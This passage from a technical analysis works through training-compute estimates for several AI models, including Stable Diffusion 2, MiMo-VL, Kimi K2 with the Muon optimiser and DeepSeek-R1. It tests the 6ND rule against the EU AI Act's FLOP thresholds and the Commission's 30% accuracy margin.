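Patel and colleagues measured how fast they could train this design and calculated that the original schedule, 1.1 billion images at 256 × 256 pixels and 1.7 billion at 512 × 512, would take 21,000 A100 hours. At the Commission's peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could perform at most 2.3 × 10²² FLOP in that time. Two runs with the same design and data need the same number of operations for the model, however slow the software is, so this limit would also apply to the original run, except that Patel and colleagues stored the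 outputs of the frozen networks instead of computing them for every batch. Without this and other improvements, their software was 2.7 times slower, which would mean about 57,000 hours and at most 6.2 × 10²² FLOP.

NVIDIA's published training speeds for Stable Diffusion support the same conclusion. At those speeds, training on the 1.7 billion larger images would take about 14,000 A100 hours, assuming eight chips per machine.

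A rough operation count is lower still. If the weights of an 860-million-parameter U-Net were reused as often as those of the U-Net in *All are Worth Words*, a training image would take 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP at the lower resolution and about four times that at the higher one:

- 1.1 billion images × 1.1 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP
- 1.7 billion images × 4.3 × 10¹² = 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

The total before adding the frozen networks is 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a thirteenth of the Commission's estimate. This implies 4% utilisation over the 200,000 hours.

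Inefficient software could explain part of this low figure. The hours may also cover more than the base model. Stability AI's *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1* describes another 290,000 training steps at higher resolution, with 2,048 images per step. Those steps would add roughly two thirds to the operation count, but the total would still be far below 10²³.

If Model B is Stable Diffusion 2, its training compute is well below the threshold rather than at it. The seven other models on the Commission's list are language models, so the list would contain no evidence that a typical image generator with a billion parameters takes 10²³ FLOP to train. A provider in this position should count the operations, or at least measure utilisation, before relying on an assumed utilisation of 50%.

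### MiMo-VL: a vision-language model trained in stages

Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with three components. An image encoder processes patches of 14 × 14 pixels, a small network called the projector converts its output into the format of text tokens, and a language model reads these visual tokens together with the text. The name of the model, MiMo-VL-7B, gives its size as 7 billion parameters, and Xiaomi trained it on 2.4 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. 6ND therefore gives

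6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2.4 × 10¹² = 1.01 × 10²³ FLOP

which is 1% above the EU's lower threshold. This is how Wang and colleagues estimate compute for large vision-language models.

The component-by-component sum also needs the encoder's size and the number of patches it processes. The encoder has about 0.63 billion parameters, based on its layer sizes (32 layers, 1,280 wide, with three weight matrices in each feed-forward block). Encoders of this kind usually have a projector that merges four neighbouring patches into one visual token, so the encoder processes four patches for each visual token the language model receives. If MiMo-VL does this and half of its training tokens are visual, the encoder processes an average of two patches per training token. That makes 1.26 billion weight uses per token, compared with 7 billion in the language model.

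| Stage | Tokens | Components trained | k, encoder | k, language model | Encoder (FLOP) | Language model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 billion | Projector | 2 | 4 | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | 8.4 × 10²¹ |
| 2 | 167 billion | Encoder, projector | 6 | 4 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | 1.4 trillion | All | 6 | 6 | 1.06 × 10²² | 5.88 × 10²² |
| 4 | 550 billion | All | 6 | 6 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2.31 × 10²² |

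The projector is small enough to ignore. In stage 1, only the projector learns, but the language model's k is still four because the loss is computed from the language model's output and the gradients have to pass back through the model to reach the projector. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of first stage, so Xiaomi is not the only developer to use one.

The total is 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, about 10% more than 6ND gives. 6ND overcounts the frozen language model in the first two stages by 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which partly offsets its omission of the encoder's 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Using a factor of four for every frozen parameter, as Erben and colleagues do, would add only 8% to stage 1 and less than 1% to the total.

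The share of visual tokens affects the total more. The total is 1.02 × 10²³ FLOP with 20% visual tokens and 1.22 × 10²³ with 80%. Below about 15%, the total falls under the threshold.

This estimate does not yet include attention. Freezing the language model does not reduce its attention compute, because that computation uses no weights and its backward pass computes only gradients for inputs. Xiaomi used sequences of 8,000 tokens in the first three stages and 32,000 in the last. If each sequence were one continuous text, attention in the language model would add 2.9 × 10²² FLOP and bring the total to 1.41 × 10²³, which is 40% above 6ND and outside the Commission's margin. Attention would add less if the sequences packed together several shorter examples.

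MiMo-VL's legal class may depend less on these details than on earlier training. Xiaomi started from a finished language model, MiMo-7B-Base, and the image encoder of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. A language model of this size passes 10²³ FLOP after 2.4 trillion tokens, and several much smaller models on the European Commission's list were trained on more tokens than that. When a provider builds on existing weights, the Commission includes the compute used to train them in the cumulative total, but that total applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. The lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP uses a narrower count of compute for parameter updates, and the Commission does not say whether this covers updates made before the weights became part of the new model.

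### MOSS-VL: visual tokens that bypass the language model

The OpenMOSS Team's *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a design for which 6ND errs in the opposite direction. In MOSS-VL, visual tokens never enter the main language model. Twelve additional cross-attention layers pass information from the visual tokens to the text tokens, so the model can take in new video frames while writing an answer.

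MOSS-VL has 11.3 billion parameters: about 8.2 billion in the language model, 2.3 billion in the cross-attention layers and 0.8 billion in the encoder and projector. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, including visual ones, over six stages, so 6ND gives 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. But the language model and nearly all the weights in the cross-attention layers process only text tokens, because each cross-attention layer includes a large feed-forward block for text.

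Assuming again that half of the tokens are visual, the text tokens take 4.0 × 10²² FLOP and the visual tokens about 0.9 × 10²². These figures account for the first stage, in which the team trained only the projector and the cross-attention layers, but they leave out attention between tokens. The total, 4.9 × 10²² FLOP, is about half of the 6ND figure. A larger share of video would lower the total further, whereas in MiMo-VL more visual tokens mean more compute.

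Two vision-language models with similar parameter and token counts can thus differ by more than a factor of two in training compute. To tell which case applies, the person making the estimate needs a diagram showing which tokens go through which component.

### Byte-level models

Several networks can also process the same text at different levels of detail. H-Net, the model in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, takes bytes as input instead of tokens. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, with one per letter in plain English. H-Net's outer layers process every byte and learn where to divide the text into chunks. The inner network, which contains most of the parameters, processes only one item per chunk, and further outer layers convert its output into predictions for individual bytes.

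If a training run covers B bytes and the average chunk is r bytes long, the compute, leaving out attention and other mixing, is

C = 6 × N(outer) × B + 6 × N(inner) × B/r

Suppose that a model has 0.1 billion parameters in its outer layers and 1.5 billion in its inner network, and that its developer trains it on 15 trillion bytes with an average of five bytes per chunk:

- Outer layers: 6 × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 9.0 × 10²¹ FLOP
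- Inner network: 6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹² = 2.7 × 10²² FLOP

The total is 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. With all 1.6 billion parameters as N and the number of bytes as D, 6ND gives 1.44 × 10²³ FLOP, which is four times the total and wrongly puts the model above the EU's lower threshold. With the number of chunks as D, it gives 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, which is 20% too low but within the Commission's margin.

A model can also group chunks into larger chunks, and each level then needs its own term. The average chunk length has to come from the training run, because the model learns where to put the boundaries, and they may fall differently in code or Chinese than in English prose. In this example, an average of four bytes instead of five would raise the total by 19%, so a developer should log the number of chunks as well as bytes.

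## Kimi K2 and the Muon optimiser: training methods that change the work per token

Most of the corrections so far have changed N or D, or added attention. Some training methods change the factor of six instead, because they break one of the two assumptions behind it: that every token goes through one forward and one backward pass, and that updating the weights takes almost no compute. A provider who reports 6ND stays within the Commission's 30% margin as long as the true figure is between 4.2 and 7.8 FLOP per parameter per token.

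Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a good model for checking how much compute optimiser updates take. Moonshot trained it with a variant of Muon, an optimiser that does thousands of times more arithmetic per update than the usual one. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. 6ND gives 3.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

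### What an optimiser does

After the backward pass produces a gradient for every weight, the optimiser calculates how far to move each weight. Adam, for years the standard choice, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients also change by a useful amount.

Adam's update takes about 15 operations per weight, however many tokens the batch contains. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the forward and backward passes of a dense model take 24 million FLOP per weight. Adam would add proportionally more compute for a model like K2, because it would update all 1.04 trillion weights while each token uses only 32.6 billion of them. Even so, with K2's batches of 67 million tokens, it would add only about a millionth to 6ND.

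Muon updates a whole weight matrix at once. It keeps a running total of recent gradients, called the momentum, which has the same shape as the matrix. A few directions usually dominate the momentum, and Muon evens them out so that the update has about the same strength in every direction. Doing this exactly would take a lot of compute, so Muon approximates it with a procedure called Newton-Schulz.

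### The Newton-Schulz step

Let X be the momentum for one table, scaled down and turned if necessary so that its number of rows, n, is no larger than its number of columns, m. Each iteration performs three matrix multiplications, with a, b and c as fixed numbers:

- A = XXᵀ, which takes 2mn² FLOP
- B = bA + cA², which takes 2n³
- X ← aX + BX, which takes another 2mn²

Zhang, Amsel and colleagues (2026), in *Gram Newton-Schulz*, give the total for T iterations as T × (4mn² + 2n³). Muon normally uses five. The table has mn weights, so the cost per weight is

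T × (4n + 2n²/m) FLOP

Since n is no larger than m, this is at most 6Tn. In a dense model, the forward and backward passes take 6B FLOP per weight for a batch of B tokens. Dividing one by the other gives

overhead ≤ T × n ÷ B

The shorter side of a table of weights is rarely longer than the model's width, so an estimator can use the width for n. The overhead doesn't depend on the number of layers or the length of the run. For K2, which has a width of 7,168, the overhead is 5 × 7,168 ÷ 67 million, or about 0.05%.

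That figure is too low, because K2 is not dense. Muon updates all 384 routed experts in a layer after every batch, but each token goes through only eight of them. An average expert therefore sees a forty-eighth of the batch, about 1.4 million tokens. On the other hand, the expert tables are only 2,048 wide on their shorter side. The full calculation for one batch is:

- One expert table of 2,048 × 7,168 weights: 6.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP
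- × 69,300 such tables (three per expert, 385 experts per layer including the shared one, 60 layers) = 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
- 6N × 67 million tokens = 1.31 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Muon's overhead is a little under 0.4%, and the attention tables hardly change it. That is seven times what the simple formula gives, but still far too small to matter. Muon used about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP over the whole run of about 231,000 updates.

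Moonshot also added a safeguard called QK-Clip. If the largest attention score in a head exceeds 100, the optimiser scales down the weights that produce that head's queries and keys. The forward pass has already computed the scores, so QK-Clip adds only a few multiplications per weight.

Attention adds far more to K2's total than the optimiser does. Moonshot based K2's design on DeepSeek-V3, and if the attention heads are the same size, attention adds about 8% at the 4,096-token context used for nearly all of pre-training. That makes the total 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.4 × 10²⁴ if the 460 billion tokens of the final phases were not included in the 15.5 trillion. Both figures are about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and neither includes fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

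### When the batch is small

Muon adds a fixed amount of computation per update, so its share of the total grows as the batch shrinks. Pre-training batches usually contain millions of tokens, but fine-tuning batches can be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning Llama 3 70B, a dense model 8,192 wide, with 131,072 tokens per batch. The formula gives an overhead of at most 5 × 8,192 ÷ 131,072, or 31%. Summing the overhead layer by layer gives a lower figure, 24%, because many of the tables are much longer than they are wide. That is within the Commission's margin, but with batches of 100,000 tokens the overhead would be just outside it.

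They estimate that Newton-Schulz would take 17% of the training time in this case, assuming 897 milliseconds per update. Elsewhere in the same calculation they give 250 milliseconds, but the operations would take an H100 about 500 milliseconds even at peak speed, so the larger number is probably right.

An operation's share of training time can differ from its share of the arithmetic by much more than this. For K2, Zhang and colleagues estimate that Newton-Schulz takes about 2% of training time on a hypothetical cluster of 2,048 H100s, five times its share of the operations. The main reason is that their cluster has eight groups of chips, each with a full copy of the model, and every group repeats the same Newton-Schulz calculation. Sending the results between groups would reduce the arithmetic but take time. Newton-Schulz's share of the time would rise further if the forward and backward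 passes used 8-bit numbers, because Newton-Schulz needs 16-bit ones.

Such repetition is common. NVIDIA's training software has a "duplicated mode" in which several chips that share a table all run the full iterations on it. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another model trained with Muon, describes assigning each table to a single chip, which does the calculation once. The Commission doesn't mention duplicated optimiser work. Counting it once is sensible because the copies add nothing to the model, but a hardware-based estimate may include all of them.

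NVIDIA also measured K2's training speed on 256 of its GB300 chips. Each chip delivered 1,029 trillion FLOP/s for the model and 51 trillion for Muon, an overhead of 5%. NVIDIA doesn't give the batch size, but about five million tokens would produce this ratio. A provider who calculates utilisation from such figures has to know whether they include the optimiser. The hardware-based estimate covers Muon only if it uses the combined figure of 1,080 trillion.

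Muon's operations should count in principle, because the European Commission includes all compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" and Muon's Newton-Schulz iteration computes the update itself. But the Commission's general formula multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, so it omits the optimiser. A provider who fine-tunes with small batches should therefore add the optimiser's operations as a separate term.

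The term also depends on how the software computes it. XXᵀ is symmetric, so a program can compute half of it and copy the rest. Zhang and colleagues also do most of the iterations on the small n × n table instead of the full one. For K2's experts, their method takes 56% fewer operations than the standard one and produces practically the same update.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo is an older optimiser that also works on whole tables. It keeps running totals of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient, to record how the gradients vary together along the rows and along the columns. It then multiplies the gradient on each side by an inverse root of the corresponding total. Finding these roots requires decomposing each total into its main directions, which is the step that takes the most compute. The directions change slowly, so developers usually repeat the decomposition only periodically and reuse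 the result for the steps in between.

For a square table of width d, updating the two totals takes 4d³ FLOP and the multiplications from both sides take another 4d³. A decomposition takes roughly 10d³, depending on the algorithm, and there are two of them. If the optimiser repeats them every f steps, the average cost per step is

8d³ + 20d³/f FLOP

Dividing by 6B × d², the compute used by the forward and backward passes, gives an overhead of (1.3 + 3.3/f) × d/B. With f = 10, this is 1.7 × d/B, a third of Muon's overhead.

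SOAP runs Adam in the directions that Shampoo finds. At every step, it converts the gradient and the momentum into those directions and converts the update back, which raises the regular compute to about 16d³ FLOP. It can refresh the directions with a method that needs less compute, about 10d³ FLOP for both sides together.

The table shows the overhead for a dense model with square tables 8,192 wide.

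| Optimiser | Batch of 4 million tokens | Batch of 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.00006% | 0.002% |
| Muon, five iterations | 1.0% | 31% |
| Shampoo, decomposition every 10 steps | 0.3% | 10% |
| Shampoo, decomposition at every step | 1.0% | 29% |
| SOAP, new directions every 10 steps | 0.6% | 18% |

Shampoo handles long tables less efficiently than Muon because it also decomposes the total for the longer side. If a table is four times as long as it is wide, Shampoo's overhead with f = 10 rises from 1.7 to about 6 times n/B, while Muon's falls from 5 to 3.75 times n/B. Developers can avoid most of Shampoo's increase by cutting long tables into square blocks. At pre-training batch sizes, neither optimiser's overhead comes near the margin.

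### Two passes per token

Sharpness-aware minimisation changes the number of passes because it computes two gradients at each step. It aims to find weights that still work well after small changes, on the theory that such weights cope better with new data. After computing the first gradient, the software moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. It computes the second gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

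Each token therefore goes through two forward and two backward passes, so training takes 12ND FLOP. Reporting 6ND would give half the true compute, which is well outside the margin. Llama 3.1 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 6ND. If Meta had trained it this way, it would have taken 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

Some variants save compute by taking the extra gradient only at every k-th step, which gives 6 × (1 + 1/k) × ND. 6ND is still acceptable at k = 4, where the coefficient is 7.5, but too low at k = 3, where it is 8. The full method doubles the compute, which makes it unattractive for large pre-training runs, so estimators are more likely to encounter it in smaller models or in fine-tuning.

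### Training without gradients

Evolution strategies do without the backward pass. The software makes many slightly different copies of the model by adding random numbers to the weights, tests each copy on the task, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. Each copy needs only forward passes, so testing it on D tokens takes 2ND. With P copies, one round takes

C = 2 × P × N × D

6ND can be too low or too high here, depending on how D is defined. If D is the number of tokens in the test set, 6ND is correct only for three copies and too low for more than three. If D is the total number of tokens that all the copies process, 6ND gives three times the actual compute.

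Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried an even simpler method on language models that had finished pre-training. They made randomly changed copies of the model, tested each copy once with no further search, and let the best (usually 50) vote on each answer. With the same training FLOP, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning and evolution strategies on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gan and Isola add that part of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

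In one experiment they tested 5,000 candidates of a 7-billion-parameter model. Suppose that each candidate processed 100,000 tokens:

2 × 5,000 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Putting the 100,000 tokens into 6ND would give a figure more than 1,600 times too low. The correct total is still less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's lower threshold, so the mistake would matter only if a developer used the method on a far larger scale. The count includes the 4,950 rejected candidates because the developer could not have found the best 50 without testing the others. Answering each question 50 times after training is part of using the model, so the count leaves it out.

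### Recomputing activations

Repeating the whole forward pass to save memory brings the chips' work to 8ND, but Moonshot repeated only part of it for K2. The largest repeated part was the last of the three matrix multiplications in each expert. Across the active experts, this multiplication uses 7.9 billion weights, and at two FLOP per weight it adds 8% to 6N. Moonshot also repeated some of the attention projections, which adds roughly another 2% if their sizes follow DeepSeek-V3. In total, recomputation took about 25 times as many operations as Muon.

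The European Commission's exemption for recomputation makes sense, because recomputed results are identical to the originals and teach the model nothing more. The guidelines list the exemption only for the cumulative total, but the narrower count for the 10²³ threshold presumably leaves recomputation out too, since it would be odd to include something that the wider count omits. This could matter to a provider whose model took 8 × 10²² FLOP by 6ND, because full recomputation would raise the count to 1.07 × 10²³.

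A provider who mistakenly includes full recomputation still narrowly meets the accuracy standard, because 6ND is 25% below 8ND and the allowed margin is 30%.

### One-bit models

BitNet is a language model design that rounds each weight to a single bit, representing +1 or −1. In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient for such models could be as low as 0.16 instead of 6. They divide 6 by 38.3 because, in the energy figures they use for a model with 30 billion parameters, an ordinary transformer's operations use 38.3 times as much energy as BitNet's.

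This confuses energy with operations. The energy an operation takes depends on how many transistors switch, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers switches many more than adding two small integers. BitNet greatly reduces the energy per operation but removes few operations. By the same reasoning, moving a training run to a more efficient chip would reduce its training compute, even though the chip would do the same arithmetic. The coefficient would vary from 0.15 to 0.68, because the study reports energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times. The footnote with the calculation also refers to inference (running a finished model), whereas the six in 6ND is for training.

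The study's own annex counts all operations equally regardless of precision, as does the Commission. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the operations that such a model actually performs. That can be done with the derivation of 6ND:

- In the forward pass, multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a sign. If this counts as nothing, the additions remain, at one FLOP per weight instead of two.
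- The gradient for the inputs uses the same one-bit weights, so it also falls from two to one.
- The gradient for the weights multiplies the layer's inputs by the gradients of its outputs. Neither consists of single bits, so it still takes two.

The lowest defensible coefficient is therefore about 4. In practice it is usually 6, because developers train these models on ordinary chips, which multiply by rounded weights the same way as by any others. Developers also keep a more precise copy of every weight during training, since most updates are too small to change the rounded weight.

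For a one-bit model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, and 0.16ND gives 3.2 × 10²³, which is far below it. 4ND gives 8 × 10²⁴, also below the threshold, so the model's legal class could depend on whether flipping a sign counts as an operation. Chips built for one-bit training might add whole numbers rather than floating-point numbers. The Commission's rule covers different floating-point precisions and doesn't settle that case.

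### Which methods fit the margin

The table gives the true number of FLOP per parameter per token, leaving out attention. For K2, parameters means active parameters.

| Method | Coefficient | Is 6ND within 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 6.00 | Yes |
| Muon, Kimi K2 | 6.02 | Yes |
| Muon, Llama 3 70B with 131,072 tokens per batch | 7.4 | Yes |
| Sharpness-aware, extra gradient every fourth step | 7.5 | Yes |
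| Sharpness-aware, every step | 12 | No |
| Evolution strategies, P copies tested on D tokens each | 2P | Only if P = 3 |
| Full recomputation | 8 on the chips, 6 for the Commission | Yes |
| One-bit weights | 4 to 6 | Yes at 6, no at 4 |

The margin applies to the combined error from all sources. Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B with Muon and 131,072 tokens per batch takes 24% more compute than 6ND predicts. If the texts are 8,192 tokens long, attention adds nearly 8%. Either error alone would be within the margin, but together they put 6ND just outside it.

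## DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaGo Zero: reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it generates itself. Generating them takes forward passes that 6ND leaves out, and developers discard many of the answers without training on them. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3 and released in January 2025. Estimates of how much its reinforcement learning added to V3's compute range from less than 1% to 20%. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, choosing the moves took more than 99% of the compute.

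### The training loop

Each round of reinforcement learning has three steps:

- The model generates several answers, called rollouts, to each of a set of questions.
- A program or another model scores them. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests.
- Training software updates the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

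The updated model then generates the next set of rollouts. DeepSeek used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each rollout with the others for the same question:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

DeepSeek generated 16 rollouts per question. If four are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update pushes the model towards the correct rollouts and away from the wrong ones.

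GRPO often uses a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model in training. The software compares the probabilities that the two models give each token and penalises the model in training for drifting too far from the reference. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method, also trains a value network, which is often as large as the model and predicts the score from an unfinished rollout. PPO uses these predictions where GRPO uses the group average.

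### The count per token

For GRPO with a reference model, every generated token takes

- 2N to generate
- 2N for the reference model to read
- 6N for the update, which has a forward and a backward pass

That adds up to 10N, or 8N without a reference model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this count for chess-playing language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters.

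Gan and Isola's 8N for GRPO consists of 2N for the model's forward pass, 2N for the reference model and 4N for the backward pass. This leaves out a forward pass, because the model needs one to generate the rollout and another for the update. The generation pass can't be reused for the update because generation software doesn't keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, and the weights may have changed in the meantime. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also counts 8N for GRPO, which is correct in that case because the training used no reference model.

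Gan and Isola's 14N for PPO leaves out the same pass. If the value network is as large as the model, the corrected figure is 16N, or 18N if the software also runs the value network over the finished rollouts before the update, as it usually does to calculate the advantages. Gan and Isola used their counts to give every method the same compute budget, so GRPO got 25% more compute than they intended and PPO at least 14% more. Their finding that random search mostly keeps up with both methods is therefore slightly stronger than it seems.

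A reward model of the same size, which scores rollouts when no simple rule can, adds another 2N. DeepSeek used reward models only for general questions, which it included in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. (Whether the compute for training a reward model counts is a separate question.)

### Rollouts discarded or used more than once

If all the rollouts for a question get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and generates more until it has enough groups with differing scores. Ding and colleagues count one forward pass for every rollout, plus the equivalent of three more for each rollout that the software keeps.

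Their approach can be extended to cover reference models and repeated use. If the software keeps a share k of the generated tokens and trains on each of them e times,

FLOP per generated token = 2N + k × (2N + 6N × e)

where the 2N in brackets is for the reference model, if there is one, and assumes that it reads only the rollouts that the software keeps. Its results can be stored, so it reads each of them once.

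| Method | FLOP per generated token | FLOP per token kept |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no reference model | 8N | 8N |
| GRPO with reference model | 10N | 10N |
| PPO with reference model and equally large value network | 16N | 16N |
| GRPO with reference model, four updates per rollout | 28N | 28N |
| GRPO, no reference model, a quarter kept | 3.5N | 14N |
| GRPO, no reference model, one in a hundred kept | 2.06N | 206N |

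A provider who reported 6ND for the reinforcement learning stage alone would be outside the Commission's margin in all of these cases, whether D is the number of tokens generated or the number kept. The closest case is GRPO without a reference model, where the true figure is 33% above the reported one. But the margin applies to the whole training run, so the error matters only if this stage is a substantial part of the run's compute.

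Harder questions lead to more discarded rollouts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a hard problem as one that the model practically never solves in 512 attempts. If the chance of success is p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to find one correct answer. At one in a thousand, generation takes 2,000N for every 6N of training on the correct answer. Setlur and colleagues save correct answers and give the model the start of one as a hint. With this method, the model reached the same training score with half the compute, including the compute for finding the saved answers. A developer who already had such answers from an earlier project might not count the compute used to find them.

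The values of k and e may be known only from logs. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one program adds rollouts to a shared store while another draws training examples from it at its own pace, so the trainer may use a rollout several times or not at all. Wrong answers also have a weight of zero in the loss, so the training compute depends on whether the software skips them or still runs the forward and backward passes on them.

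Discarded rollouts should count, like the rejected candidates in Gan and Isola's random search, because the developer needed them to find the useful ones. The European Commission's cumulative total also includes generating synthetic data, which is much the same as generating rollouts. The rules that Erben and colleagues propose are less clear. They would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. This covers the rollouts used for training, but a provider could argue that a discarded rollout was never an input.

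### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Before each move, it looked ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen directly, and training moved the network's choices closer to the search's.

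Erben and colleagues estimate that the search takes about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and that training on that move takes 10¹¹ FLOP. They describe this as a difference of two orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 540, which is closer to three. The search takes more compute because it evaluates many positions for each move. Training on a position takes as much compute as three forward passes, so one pass takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP and the search is equivalent to about 1,600 passes.

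Counting only the updates would therefore miss 99.8% of the compute. For a run of five billion moves, the updates take 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the search takes 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The search alone exceeds the EU's lower threshold, but a program that can only play Go is not a general-purpose model. A language model would split its compute between generating answers and updates in about the same ratio if it solved each problem once in 1,600 attempts and trained only on the correct answer.

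Erben and colleagues would count all of the search compute, partly because the positions were tailored to AlphaGo Zero's current state and would have been much less useful for training another model. This is less true of data generated by language models. Setlur and colleagues got similar gains when they trained a Llama model with hints taken from a Qwen model's answers. If data counted only when nobody else could use it, many language-model rollouts might not count, even though generating them is just as much a part of training.

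### How much compute DeepSeek-R1 took

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to V3's base model. It then used some of R1-Zero's answers to start the training of R1, which alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues say about 20% of R1's compute went into post-training, citing a 2025 estimate by Ege Erdil. The source is probably Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which puts V3's training at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In a later newsletter written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI gives R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as one fifth of the pre-training compute of its base model, V3. That would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 17% of pre-training and reinforcement learning combined, rather than 20%.

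DeepSeek's chip hours suggest a much smaller share. According to the appendices of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and R1 about 80 hours on the same number. Generating data for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip hours.

- R1-Zero: 512 × 198 = 101,000 chip hours
- R1: 512 × 80 = 41,000 chip hours
- Data for fine-tuning: 5,000 chip hours

The total of 147,000 GPU-hours is 5.3% of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek gives for V3. The 20% estimate can't be right if these hours are complete. The chips could have performed at most 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in that time at 16-bit precision, less than the 6 × 10²³ that the estimate requires for R1-Zero alone. At 8-bit precision, they would have needed 57% utilisation to reach that figure, three times what DeepSeek achieved in pre-training.

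The number of rollouts allows a check that doesn't depend on utilisation. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025; peer-reviewed, in *Nature*) reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, using each rollout once. Training used a reference model, so the compute per token is 10N, or 3.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP with V3's 37 billion active parameters.

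Rollouts could be up to 32,768 tokens long for the first 8,200 steps and up to 65,536 after that. In a model with V3's design, attention adds 27% to the compute for the weights at 8,000 tokens, 111% at 32,768 and 221% at 65,536. Ding and colleagues include attention in their count, but Shen and colleagues leave it out, as do Gan and Isola. The table gives the result for several average lengths, treating all rollouts as equally long. It uses the detailed count of 3.96 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's compute.

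| Length of rollouts | Tokens generated | 10N per token (FLOP) | With attention (FLOP) | Share of V3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 8.9 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| 16,000 tokens | 85 billion | 3.2 × 10²² | 4.9 × 10²² | 1.2% |
| Always the maximum | 211 billion | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.95 × 10²³ | 4.9% |

Even if every rollout had reached the maximum length, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have taken only 5% as much compute as training V3. The true share is probably closer to 0.5%. Rollouts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and the examples that DeepSeek later collected for fine-tuning R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens for mathematics and 7,400 for code. Wrong answers may well have been longer, so 8,000 tokens seems a reasonable guess for the average rollout length.

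The 20% estimate was probably too high because it relied on a guess at the number of rollouts. The experts who advised the JRC finished in June 2025, before the *Nature* paper with the batch size and chip hours came out that September. The 5% figure is correct as a share of chip hours, but it overstates the share of operations because the chips did far less useful arithmetic per hour than in pre-training. At peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have done 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in the hours used for R1-Zero, so 2.0 × 10²² FLOP implies utilisation of about 6%, compared with 39% for V3.

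If the rest of the work ran at the same utilisation, all 147,000 hours come to about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP. This brings R1's cumulative total to about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40% of the systemic-risk threshold. Adding 20% to V3's compute instead would give 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the threshold, so the disagreement doesn't affect R1's legal class.

### Why chip hours are misleading

A utilisation of 6% is plausible for reinforcement learning because generating text uses chips inefficiently. In pre-training, the model processes all the tokens of a text at once, but in generation it produces them one at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each one.

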